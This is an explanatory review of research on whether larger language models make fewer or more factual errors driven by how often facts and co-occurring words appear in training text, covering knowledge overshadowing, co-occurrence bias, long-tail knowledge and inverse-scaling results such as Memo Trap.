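# Whether larger language models make fewer or more frequency-driven factual errors

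## How frequency in training text causes factual errors

A large language model, a program that generates text, can answer many factual questions without looking anything up because its training text has left traces of those facts in it. Some of its wrong answers appear alongside the subject more often in that text than the right answer does. For example, GPT-J, an open model from 2021, completes a sentence about where the film *La Promesse* comes from with "France", although the film is Belgian. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found 3,420 documents in GPT-J's training text that mention *La Promesse* together with France, and 87 that mention it with Belgium.

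A frequency-driven error is a wrong answer that a model gives because the answer, or its link to words in the question, is more common in the training text than the right one. Few doubt that such errors occur, but researchers disagree about whether larger models make fewer of them.

### Next-token prediction and likelihood training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model then picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-J has six billion parameters, and some recent models have more than a trillion.

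In likelihood training, an algorithm runs through the training text and changes the parameters so that each token that actually comes next becomes more probable. The quantity that it minimises is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ log p(token | all tokens before it)

The sum runs over every token in the training text, so a statement that appears a thousand times contributes to it a thousand times, whether or not the statement is true or important.

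*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses two greetings as an example, in which "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". If the training text holds 100 copies of the New Year greeting for each copy of the other (an imbalance ratio of 100:1), a model that ignored the middle word would minimize its loss by always giving "Year" a probability of 100/101. Its average loss on the last word would then be only about 0.056 (in natural logarithms). At a ratio of 2:1, the lowest loss it could reach would be about 0.64, more than eleven times as much. Training therefore pushes only weakly against the mistake when one case is far more common. If the program always picks the most probable token, a model that ignores the middle word will complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" every time.

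Minimizing the loss does not require this mistake, though, because a model that used the middle word could bring the loss on the last word down to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the corresponding point about language as a whole. A model that exactly matched the distribution of an error-free training text would make no errors, but this would take a prohibitive amount of data, so real models do not match it exactly.

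Pretraining, which trains a model to assign high likelihood to a large body of text, produces a base model. Most models then go through post-training, which shapes how they answer questions and whether they decline to answer.

### What "scale" can mean

Claims that "scale" helps or hurts can refer to different things. Here, "scale" alone means the number of parameters, which is its most common meaning. The models in BLOOM, an open multilingual family, range from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and comparing them comes close to changing size alone. Scale can also mean the amount of training text or the number of passes over it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters for a single pass over C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing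 models on small sets of artificial facts for 40 passes. Computing power, or compute, grows with all three, so claims about compute alone don't identify which one caused the effect.

Adding parameters, repeating the training text, and adding new text affect rare facts differently. Adding parameters gives a model more capacity to keep France and Belgium apart, but the training text still mentions France 3,420 times and Belgium 87 times. A second pass through the text doubles how often the model sees each mention but leaves the ratio unchanged. The model may also learn less from repeated sentences than from the same fact in new wording. Adding text can provide that new wording and, in principle, change the ratio.

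New text often resembles existing text. Kandpal and colleagues counted the supporting documents for a set of trivia questions in five large text collections, which different groups had gathered by different methods. The rank correlations between the counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others.

Comparisons between commercial models seldom separate these meanings, since a newer and larger model has usually also had more or better text.

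### The long tail

Some words occur far more often than others. In the Brown Corpus, a sample of about a million words of American English from 1961, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. The counts continue to fall fairly regularly, down to words that occur once. Zipf's law describes this pattern. The frequency of the *k*th most common item is proportional to 1/*k*^α, with α close to 1 for words.

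Names and topics follow a similar pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted the law to 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, and found an exponent of 1.23. At that exponent, the thousandth most common concept is about 4,900 times rarer than the most common one. Their test topics range from climate change, with about 1,200,000 works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32.

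The long tail is the mass of facts that each appear only a few times. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) show how large it is in *Head-to-Tail*. They ranked the entries of several databases by popularity and divided each ranking into a head, a torso and a tail, each with one third of the total popularity.

| Part of the ranking | Titles in IMDb (films) | Books in Goodreads | Entities in DBpedia (drawn from Wikipedia) |
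|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Head | 767 | 3,150 | 103,564 |
| Torso | 4,113 | 7,304 | 1,255,113 |
| Tail | 7,536,482 | 126,134 | 6,600,206 |

The measure of popularity for IMDb is the number of votes. The 767 head titles have as many votes in total as the 7.5 million tail titles, so the average head title has nearly ten thousand times as many votes as the average tail title. Votes are only a proxy for mentions in training text, and the choice of proxy affects the size of each group. Where Sun and colleagues had to count the facts recorded about an entity instead of its traffic, the torso was larger. The imbalance also appears under other measures. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training text, sorts Wikipedia's entities by the number of links to them, and the torso and tail make up 99.7% of entities.

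To connect the tail with errors, researchers need to count how often the training text supports a fact. Most use co-occurrence, the number of times two words or entities appear together. For the question of where Dante was born, Kandpal and colleagues count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This method is rough. When they read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

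The number of training documents that support an answer predicts accuracy well. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents supported the answer, and more than 55% when ten thousand did. People who had the source text in front of them did best on the questions with few supporting documents, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder.

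Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the relation is causal. They chose trivia questions with varying numbers of supporting documents, deleted all of those documents from C4 (about 30% of the collection), and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many supporting documents, and both did badly on questions that had few. The experiment shows that a model needs repeated support to answer correctly. It doesn't show what the model answers when that support is missing, which differs from one error to another.

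### Three kinds of error

**A co-occurring entity replaces the right one.** *La Promesse* is an example. Kang and Choi report others from GPT-J. It gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London (246 shared documents) instead of Detroit (19), and the owner of Bell Labs as Google (5,167) instead of Nokia (1,744). Nokia appeared with Bell Labs often, but Google did so about three times as often. Individual counts deserve some caution because two names can share a document for reasons unrelated to the question, and "la promesse" is also ordinary French for "the promise".

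**A common condition can make a model overlook a rarer one.** Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, put questions with more than one condition to OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers also published its training text, Dolma. Asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model correctly named Fei-Fei Li, but it also named a journalist, Emine Saner, and two male AI scientists, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Its list of outstanding male nurses included a woman. Asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it answered Albert Einstein.

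Zhang and colleagues call this knowledge overshadowing. In terms of probabilities, the model's answer with both conditions in the question is close to its answer with one of them left out:

p(answer | AI scientist, female) ≈ p(answer | AI scientist)

Each name on the list may be familiar and each statement in the training text may be true, but the model combines them wrongly. The imbalance ratio between the two conditions therefore matters more for this kind of error than the absolute rarity of a fact. The relative hallucination rate, the usual measure of overshadowing, compares how often the common answer appears where it is wrong with how often it appears where it is right.

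The counts for the OLMo-7B examples are 431 to 0 for the AI scientists, 112,177 to 5,124 for the nurses and only 11,365 to 7,265 for the negated question about Einstein. The zero more likely reflects how the researchers matched the two conditions in the text than an absence of women in AI from a corpus of three trillion tokens, since the model named one. The ratio of less than 2 to 1 in the Einstein case suggests that something besides frequency, perhaps a general weakness with the word "not", contributed to that answer. These are selected examples from a small 2024 model, with no error rate given. Larger models have since produced similar answers. Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, credited a paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title to Kaplan, who wrote a different, better-known paper on scaling laws.

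**A model guesses at facts it has seen too rarely.** Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model had too little information to give the right date, so it produced answers of the right form. The error did not come from a competing date displacing the correct one.

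A person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower limit on the error rate of base models. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays. The reasoning comes from a classical result in statistics, which uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new.

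Frequency can affect a model's guesses when the model fills in a missing detail with a common one. Qwen3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, did this when Smith and colleagues asked it for scholarly references. Its 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

The boundaries between the three explanations are not sharp. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel of the same title. The model may have linked the title strongly to Palahniuk's name, the title may have led it to overlook the date, or it may have guessed because it had never learned about the Woods novel. The wrong answer alone does not show which explanation is right, or even that the fact was missing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David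 and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may be able to complete a fact in the passage where it first appeared and still fail when the question uses other words.

### Two questions and four views

Researchers disagree about whether language models' bias towards common answers shrinks or grows with scale. They also disagree about whether any remaining bias is inherent in likelihood training or comes from a shortage of data and capacity that further scaling would fix.

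Experiments support four different views. Zhang and colleagues argue that larger models more often overlook rare conditions in favour of common ones, because they generalise more strongly from whatever dominates the training text. Kang and Choi hold that larger models answer more questions correctly overall but remain biased towards words that often co-occur with the subject. Smith and colleagues find that larger models recall progressively rarer facts, which suggests that the errors reflect a gap in coverage that added parameters narrow. Calderon and colleagues argue that the strongest models already store nearly all the facts they were tested on and fail mainly at recalling them, especially the rare ones.

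## The view that larger models overshadow rare conditions more

Zhang and colleagues argue in two papers, from 2024 and 2025, that larger models overshadow rare conditions more. The 2025 paper gives a formula for how quickly overshadowing increases with model size. If they are right, adding parameters makes this class of factual error worse, although it should make errors that come from missing knowledge rarer.

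### Pairs of common and rare statements

The experiments use pairs of statement groups. Within a pair, the statements share some of their tokens, and the remaining tokens determine the answer:

- common statement: shared tokens + *a* → answer *A* (*m* examples)
- rare statement: shared tokens + *b* → answer *B* (*n* examples, with *n* smaller than *m*)

For the two greetings, "Happy" is shared, "New" and "Groundhog" are the distinguishing tokens, and "Year" and "Day" are the answers. In this notation, the relative hallucination rate is

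R = p(*A* | shared, *b*) / p(*A* | shared, *a*)

When the ratio is 100%, the model gives the common answer, *A*, equally often to the rare and common questions, so the distinguishing tokens don't affect how often *A* appears. The ratio doesn't measure how often the model gives *B*, the correct answer to the rare question.

Zhang and colleagues filled these pairs with two kinds of material. The first is strings of tokens drawn at random from a model's vocabulary. Because the strings mean nothing, the researchers could set every count exactly. They could not do this with ordinary text because people can word the same fact in many ways.

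The second kind is invented facts, which the models cannot have learned beforehand. One question is when Rickard Macleod conducted groundbreaking research in psychology, and the answer is 2028. The researchers picked such dates at random, all of them in the future. Other questions are about where an event happened, a person's gender, or who is *not* a renowned physicist. The 2025 paper adds logic problems, comparisons of numbers and altered proverbs.

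In the 2025 location task, a set with a 5:1 ratio has five unrelated events that took place in "Dubai" and one that took place in "Istanbul". The events share only the question about location, so the model has to learn that one particular event is an exception. For each natural-language task, the researchers built ten such sets per ratio, which gives only ten rare statements at each ratio, although they averaged the results over five training runs.

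### Three log-linear laws

The 2025 paper relates the rate to three quantities:

- P, relative popularity, is *m*/*n*, the imbalance ratio.
- L, relative length, is the number of shared and distinguishing tokens together, divided by the number of distinguishing tokens.
- S is the number of parameters.

Zhang and colleagues vary one at a time and fit a straight line against its logarithm:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

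R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The Greek letters and the quantities with a subscript *c* are constants estimated from the data. Under each law, every doubling adds the same number of percentage points to the rate.

There is strong evidence that overshadowing increases with the relative popularity of the common condition. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented event times and varied the ratio of common to rare conditions. When the ratio rose from 10:1 to 100:1, the overshadowing rate rose from 45.7% to 70.5% for Llama-2-7B (7 billion parameters) and from 16.5% to 26.3% for Pythia-410M (410 million). All five models they tested on event times and locations had higher rates at each step up in the ratio.

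As an example of the effect of length, the 2025 paper gives the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completed with Kim Jong Un. Six tokens surround the token "singer", so L is 7. GPT-4o made a similar error when Zhang and colleagues asked it about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box. When the question was short, it put the chance of finding the cat alive at 0%. When they described the box and its contents at greater length, still stating that the cat was dead, it answered 50%, as in the original thought experiment with a living cat. These are single answers, but they illustrate how a familiar setting can outweigh one decisive word.

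On event times, the rate was 26.3% for Pythia-410M and 70.5% for Llama-2-7B at the same ratio of 100:1. Two models from the same family also differed on a set of questions about celebrities, with rates of 82.7% for Llama-2-7B and 86.1% for Llama-2-13B. The 2024 paper concludes that larger models have higher rates and calls this inverse scaling, meaning that performance gets worse as models grow.

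In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues then used the laws, with lines fitted on random tokens, to predict the rates they observed after fine-tuning on invented facts. The average relative error was 8.0%, which is the error of predicting 54% when the actual rate is 50%. Errors were slightly smaller for size than for popularity and length.

This would be impressive evidence if the same lines fit both kinds of data, but that is hard to reconcile with the 2024 results. At 100:1, Pythia-410M had a rate of 92.4% on random tokens and 26.3% on event times. A line through the first figure would overestimate the second by about 250%. The two papers may have used different lengths, which affect the rate, but the 2025 paper does not explain the difference.

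### Why better generalisation could produce more errors

Generalising means treating different cases alike when the differences don't matter. In the greetings example, a model can learn the short rule that "Happy" leads to "Year", which fails only in the rare case. Zhang and colleagues argue that larger models apply the common pattern to rare cases more often because they compress their training text more efficiently and so find such rules more readily. They also note that an earlier study by Carlini and colleagues found the same log-linear relation for memorisation, which rises with how often a passage appears, how long it is, and how large the model is.

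Two of their experiments support parts of this account. In the 2024 paper, they measured how much different training examples push the parameters in the same direction, which is associated with good generalisation. This measure rose and fell with the hallucination rate across imbalance ratios and lengths. When they then increased weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that usually improves generalisation, the hallucination rate rose. The second result is more informative because they changed something that should affect generalisation directly. It links generalisation to overshadowing, but it doesn't show that larger models generalise in this harmful way.

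The other experiment concerns whether the model has learned the rare condition at all. Zhang and colleagues developed a method called CoDA that removes a token from the question and checks whether the model's answer stays nearly the same. If it does, the token is probably overshadowed. CoDA then rescores each candidate answer *y*:

score(*y*) = log p(*y* | question) − log p(*y* | question without the token)

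CoDA lowers the score of answers that would be just as likely without the token. For the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the share of correct answers rose from 41.4% to 65.0% on event times and from 20.8% to 46.8% on random tokens. CoDA uses no further training or outside information, so the parameters must already have held information about at least some of the rare answers that ordinary decoding did not use. But some of the gain may come from penalising the common answer, which helps whenever few other answers are plausible.

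The theoretical argument is weaker. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the model's error on new examples of the *common* statements. Leaving out some detail, it has this form:

error ≤ training loss + 2μ × complexity + √(log(1/δ) / 2*m*)

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The last term shrinks as the number of common statements *m* grows, and μ shrinks as the relative length L grows, so more common statements and longer shared text lower the bound. The researchers interpret this as better generalisation. Since the hallucination rate also increases with popularity and length, they conclude that generalisation explains the increase.

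That step does not follow from the bound, because a model could handle the common statements perfectly and still answer the rare ones correctly. The bound also has no term for model size. The closest term is "complexity", which measures how well the functions available to the model can fit random noise. Zhang and colleagues treat it as constant. If it changed with size, it would normally be higher for a larger model, which would loosen the bound and imply worse generalisation.

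A different theory of compression leads to nearly the opposite conclusion about size. According to *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), a model with a fixed capacity learns frequent facts first and leaves out those whose frequency falls below a threshold, even if they appeared many times in training. The amount of knowledge a model acquires, measured in bits, grows linearly with its size, so a larger model should have room for facts that a smaller one leaves out. Both theories explain why common facts take precedence over rare ones at a given size, but only Zhang and colleagues' theory implies that the problem worsens as models grow.

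Newer work on Pythia also raises doubts about the claim that larger models generalise more readily. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) tests whether models extend a newly learned property to related categories during continued training on a fixed amount of data. The larger Pythia models memorised the new statements faster but were slower to generalise correctly from them. A model that memorises individual statements faster should, if anything, learn the exception in an overshadowing pair more easily. However, the experiment didn't include competing common and rare answers, so its results are evidence about the proposed mechanism but don't change the measured rates.

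### Does the rate rise with size?

The 2024 paper's best test of the size law uses the random-token data, because that data includes five Pythia models. These models share a design and a pretraining text, and Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned them all with the same settings. The table gives the relative hallucination rate in percent. Batch size is the number of examples the training program processes before each parameter update.

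| Model | Parameters | Batch size | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia | 160M | 16 | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| Pythia | 410M | 16 | 57.4 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia | 1B | 16 | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 16 | 66.3 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 2.8B | 16 | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
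| Phi-2 | 2.8B | 16 | 72.5 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-J | 6B | 1 | 76.6 | 85.2 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 88.8 |
| Llama-2 | 7B | 1 | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 90.3 |
| Mistral | 7B | 1 | 74.3 | 88.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 90.6 |

The averages seem to support the law from top to bottom, but within the Pythia family they barely change between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and the increase from the smallest model to the largest is only 4.8 points. At 100:1, the smallest model has a higher rate than the largest. The rates at a given ratio also rise and fall as size increases, such as from 57.4% to 38.9% to 66.3% across three successive sizes at 10:1. Repeated runs of the same model differed by less than one point, so chance variation between runs does not explain these changes.

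Size may still have an effect when the imbalance is mild. The two largest Pythia models have higher rates than the three smaller ones at 10:1, but the lowest rates at 50:1. The 2025 paper fixed popularity at 5:1 when it varied size, so its size law may describe the range where such an effect is easiest to see, and may not hold at other ratios.

Most of the increase in the table comes from the change of model family. Phi-2 and the largest Pythia model both have 2.8 billion parameters, but their averages differ by 6.6 points, more than the full range within Pythia. The results for invented facts are similar. On event times at 100:1, Phi-2 had a rate of 50.1%, above the 45.9% of GPT-J, which has more than twice as many parameters. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are the same size, had rates of 70.5% and 59.4%.

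Families differ in their pretraining text and design as well as in size. Zhang and colleagues also used different batch sizes for fine-tuning, 16 for Pythia and Phi-2 and 1 for the three larger models. With the same data and the same 40 passes, the larger models went through 16 times as many parameter updates, which could have affected how closely they fit the common statements, the rare ones or both. The gap between 26.3% for Pythia-410M and 70.5% for Llama-2-7B therefore reflects at least three differences, and nobody can say how much of it size caused.

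The 2024 paper also gives two sets of results for what it labels the same random-token task. Phi-2's rate at 100:1 is 99.0% in the main results but 47.8% in the comparison of decoding methods. Pythia-1B averages 78.4% in the first set and 35.1% in the second. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The lower figures would make the gap between Pythia-1B and Llama-2-7B, which averages 81.0% in the second set, look much larger. Both sets show a difference between model families, but the second includes no other Pythia sizes, so it can't be used to check the effect of size alone.

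The 2025 paper says that its random-token experiments trained the models from scratch on 19.6 million tokens, which could have removed the influence of pretraining. However, its appendix describes only fine-tuning, with the same settings as the 2024 paper, and a table lists 1.96 million tokens. Earlier training could explain the differences between families only if the models started from the published parameters, and the paper leaves unclear whether they did.

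Even if the size effect is real, it can't follow the formula indefinitely. The two event-time results are 26.3% at 410 million parameters and 70.5% at seven billion. With model size on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through them would reach 100% at about 46 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. A rate above 100% would mean that the model gives the common answer more often to the rare question than to the common one, which makes little sense. The curve therefore has to flatten or turn before that point, and Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B have already reached 100.0% on random tokens at 100:1. The largest model in the experiments has 13 billion parameters, so the results can't show what happens in larger models.

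No independent replication of the size law seems to have appeared by October 2026. Smith and colleagues cite the 2025 paper, but they studied whether models recall real topics of different frequency and did not use a controlled pair of competing answers. A direct replication would need several model sizes from one family, identical training settings and a range of imbalance ratios. Ideally, it would also report the share of correct rare answers separately.

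### Memo Trap and inverse scaling

The closest independent evidence comes from a test of familiar sayings. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. The contest gave prizes to 11 of its 99 submissions, including Memo Trap, a set of 936 examples by Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu. A typical prompt asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "heavy" than to "fonder", so random guessing would score 50%.

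The organisers tested series of models from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Accuracy fell steadily in most series as training compute increased. In the two exceptions, it started above chance and ended below it, despite rising slightly at the largest sizes. GPT-4 also scored below chance, and lower than every GPT-3 model. Because this pattern held across different training texts, it is much better evidence for a size effect than the comparison between Pythia and Llama-2. However, "larger" here means trained with more compute, which can come from more parameters, more data or both.

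McKenzie and colleagues attribute the decline to a conflict between the prompt and what the model absorbed in training. Larger models have memorized the saying better and seem to rely on it more and on the instruction less. In Redefine, another prizewinning task, the prompt redefines π as 462 and the model has to give π's first digit. In every series, the largest model did worse than the smallest.

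Memo Trap resembles overshadowing because in both cases the model produces a familiar continuation despite a few words that should change the answer. But in Memo Trap the unusual ending appears only in the prompt, so the model has to follow an unusual instruction rather than recall a rare fact. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this difference and present their own work as an extension to rare sequences that do appear in the training data. Memo Trap therefore supports the idea that frequent text can gain influence with scale, but it can't show that larger models get more rare facts wrong.

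The decline was also less regular than the contest suggested. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, a Google model family with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest model used about five times as much training compute as any in the original contest entries. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, including Memo Trap, kept falling on four, including Redefine, and improved throughout on one.

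PaLM's accuracy on Memo Trap, in percent, depended heavily on the prompt:

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction only | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| With one randomly chosen example | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| With one fixed example | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| With the fixed example and its reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |

The instruction alone brought only a partial recovery, and the largest model still scored below both chance and the smallest model. Adding one solved example put the largest model ahead of the smallest. When the example also spelled out its reasoning, all the models except the smallest did much better. Wei and colleagues scored this version by checking the text the model wrote instead of comparing two endings, so the smallest model's score of 4.5% partly reflects its difficulty with writing out its reasoning.

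Their tentative explanation is that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. In Memo Trap, the distractor is to complete the saying and the true task is to follow the instruction. A small model can do neither well and scores near chance. A medium-sized model can complete the saying, so it gives the usual ending. A larger model can follow the instruction instead. On this view, inverse scaling occurs at sizes where models can do the distractor task but not yet the true one.

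If overshadowing works the same way, Zhang and colleagues' models, with at most 13 billion parameters, may have covered only the part of the curve where errors increase. PaLM still did badly on Memo Trap at 62 billion. A simple version of this idea doesn't explain why GPT-4 scored below all GPT-3 models despite being much more capable. The two results may be compatible, because the same model scored very differently with different prompts in the table. A larger model can therefore have the ability to resist the familiar ending but fail to use it when given only an instruction.

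### Results with newer models

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran Prize tasks, including Memo Trap, on models that can write out their reasoning before they answer, such as Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and varied the length of that reasoning. Performance across the Prize tasks mostly stayed flat or improved with more reasoning. This fits the gain PaLM made when it had a reasoned example to imitate, but it doesn't test the effect of model size.

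*Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026), which tests models on Italian proverbs, suggests another reason such failures are hard to interpret. It gives a model the beginning of a proverb and four false endings, with "none of the other answers" as the correct choice. The prompt has to state that the options contain no typing errors, because models often answered as if the user had made a mistake. Someone who asks for a quote about absence that ends in "heavy" could seem to have made a mistake too. Some of the apparent pull towards common text may therefore come from models guessing what the user meant.

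A model's recall of familiar text also doesn't depend only on its parameter count. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of well-known riddles and measured how many each completed almost word for word. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, completed 10% of them, while Qwen3.5, with 397 billion, completed only 3%, although it closely paraphrased many others. These models come from different developers, so the comparison has the same flaw as the one between Pythia and Llama-2, but it does show that a difference between model families can outweigh a more than fivefold difference in size.

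Other recent reports of inverse scaling concern different issues. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which small models average 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. The researchers selected those problems because larger models did worse on them, and the paper links the gap to answer length. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) finds that accuracy declines faster within the long answers of larger models, relative to the errors at the start. Larger models make fewer errors at the start, so this ratio can rise even when the decline itself does not.

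*AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge across many subjects. Among models with published parameters, larger ones gave more correct answers but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' view that increasing size alone does not solve the problem, but it does not support their stronger claim that hallucination increases with size. The test also does not separate overshadowing from other causes of wrong answers.

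## The view that scale leaves co-occurrence bias in place

Kang and Choi (2023) argued, mainly using open models from 2021, that the bias towards words that often appear with the subject neither grows nor disappears as models get larger. This is a weaker claim than that of Zhang and colleagues. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, make a similar case with newer models and call errors of this type "immune to model scaling".

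### How Kang and Choi counted co-occurrence

The facts come from LAMA-TREx, a public test set in which each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Canada, capital and Ottawa. A template turns the fact into a sentence, and the model must supply the word that follows "The capital of Canada is". Kang and Choi used 29,518 facts covering 41 relations, 20,662 for fine-tuning and 8,856 for testing. They kept only facts whose answer was a single item in every model's vocabulary, which excluded many longer names.

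A model could reasonably continue that sentence with "a" or "the", so the researchers limited the words it could choose from. The loosest limit removed only function words like these. A tighter one allowed only words that correctly answered some question in the set. The tightest allowed only correct answers to questions about the same relation, so a question about a capital had only capitals as options.

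All four of the main models learned from the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text. For each entity, Kang and Choi listed the documents that mention it, and then compared the lists to find how many documents two entities share. This gave them a share for each fact:

P(object | subject) = documents with both / documents with the subject

The method skips entities of more than three tokens, which left less than 6% of the facts without a count.

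This share differs from the measure Kandpal and colleagues used, which was the number of supporting documents. If only ten documents mention an obscure film and all ten mention Belgium, the share is 1, even though the fact is very rare. A low share means that the right answer is rare *for that subject*, so the share is a better measure of competition between answers than of how often the fact appears in the training data.

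### Accuracy at each size

The main models were GPT-Neo (125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (six billion). Before fine-tuning, the larger models were more accurate, whichever words they could choose from. But models of every size were less accurate when the right answer had a smaller share.

Kang and Choi found the same pattern when they tested a subset of the questions on GPT-3.5, which has 175 billion parameters, and on two versions of ChatGPT, one of them based on GPT-4. OpenAI had not released the training text, so they still used counts from the Pile. This substitution is probably acceptable, because Kandpal and colleagues' counts agreed closely between collections.

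These results show that frequency still mattered in much larger models, but not that it mattered as much as in smaller ones. Kang and Choi plot accuracy against the share but give no coefficient for the slope at each model size. If a larger model gained more on rare answers than on common ones, its curve would be flatter but still slope upwards. The slope could also arise either because the model prefers the more frequent word or because it never learned the rare fact and is guessing.

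On the same test, a simple counting rule was correct about 60% of the time when the options were limited to right answers for the same relation. The rule chose the option that shared the most documents with the subject. GPT-J did no better. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the relation between two things. But equal scores don't show that GPT-J follows the counting rule, because the two could be right about different facts.

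Newer models also recall frequent facts more reliably. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examines OLMo at six points in its training. The probability of correct recall rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, both across all languages combined and within individual languages. This confirms the pattern in a later model, but the paper compares stages of training, not model sizes.

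### Wrong answers that appear more often than the right one

Examining a model's wrong answers helps separate a preference for frequent words from a lack of knowledge. Kang and Choi grouped GPT-J's errors by the share of the right answer and counted how often the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did.

| Average share of the right answer | Average share of GPT-J's wrong answer | Errors where the wrong answer was more frequent |
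|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 | 0.42 | 0% |
| 0.72 | 0.38 | 15% |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 42% |
| 0.18 | 0.31 | 56% |
| 0.09 | 0.29 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 78% |
| 0.02 | 0.26 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 95% |
| **All errors: 0.46** | **0.35** | **38%** |

The last column rises steeply, but some of that rise would occur even if a model picked its wrong answers at random. If the right answer appears in every document about the subject, no other word can appear in more documents, but if it appears in almost none, nearly any plausible word will.

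The middle column is better evidence of a preference. Even when the right answer rarely appeared with the subject, GPT-J's wrong answer appeared in about a quarter of the subject's documents on average. That seems high for a word picked at random from the options. However, Kang and Choi don't report the figure for random wrong answers, and places like London and France appear in documents on almost any topic.

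The bottom row shows that co-occurrence can explain only some of GPT-J's errors. In 62% of them, the wrong answer appeared with the subject no more often than the right one did. On average, the right answer had the larger share. Many of these errors must have another cause, such as a word that often follows the phrasing of the question, or a failure to recall something the training text stated often.

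This analysis covers only one model size. Repeating it for the three GPT-Neo models would have tested Kang and Choi's claim about scale much more directly than the accuracy curves do. The paper doesn't show whether the 38% would have been higher or lower in a smaller model.

### What fine-tuning changed

Kang and Choi then fine-tuned the models on the 20,662 facts for three passes. Accuracy on the other 8,856 rose substantially, and neither model size nor limiting the options made much difference any longer. This suggests that some of the larger models' original advantage came from recognising what type of word fit the sentence, which the smaller models could learn from examples.

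Accuracy still fell as the right answer's share fell, even on the facts in the fine-tuning set. All the models except the smallest memorised most of that set, but they did worse on facts whose answers had rarely appeared with the subject in the Pile. Three passes over the right answers in fine-tuning did not fully offset what the models had learned in pretraining.

The researchers also tried to reduce the bias by changing the fine-tuning set. Within each relation, they removed the 10%, 30% or 50% of facts with the highest shares, so that the models trained on a larger proportion of rare ones. They compared this with removing the same number at random. With half the set removed, GPT-J learned more of the rare facts it had trained on and fewer of the common ones. On the test facts, the two versions did about equally well.

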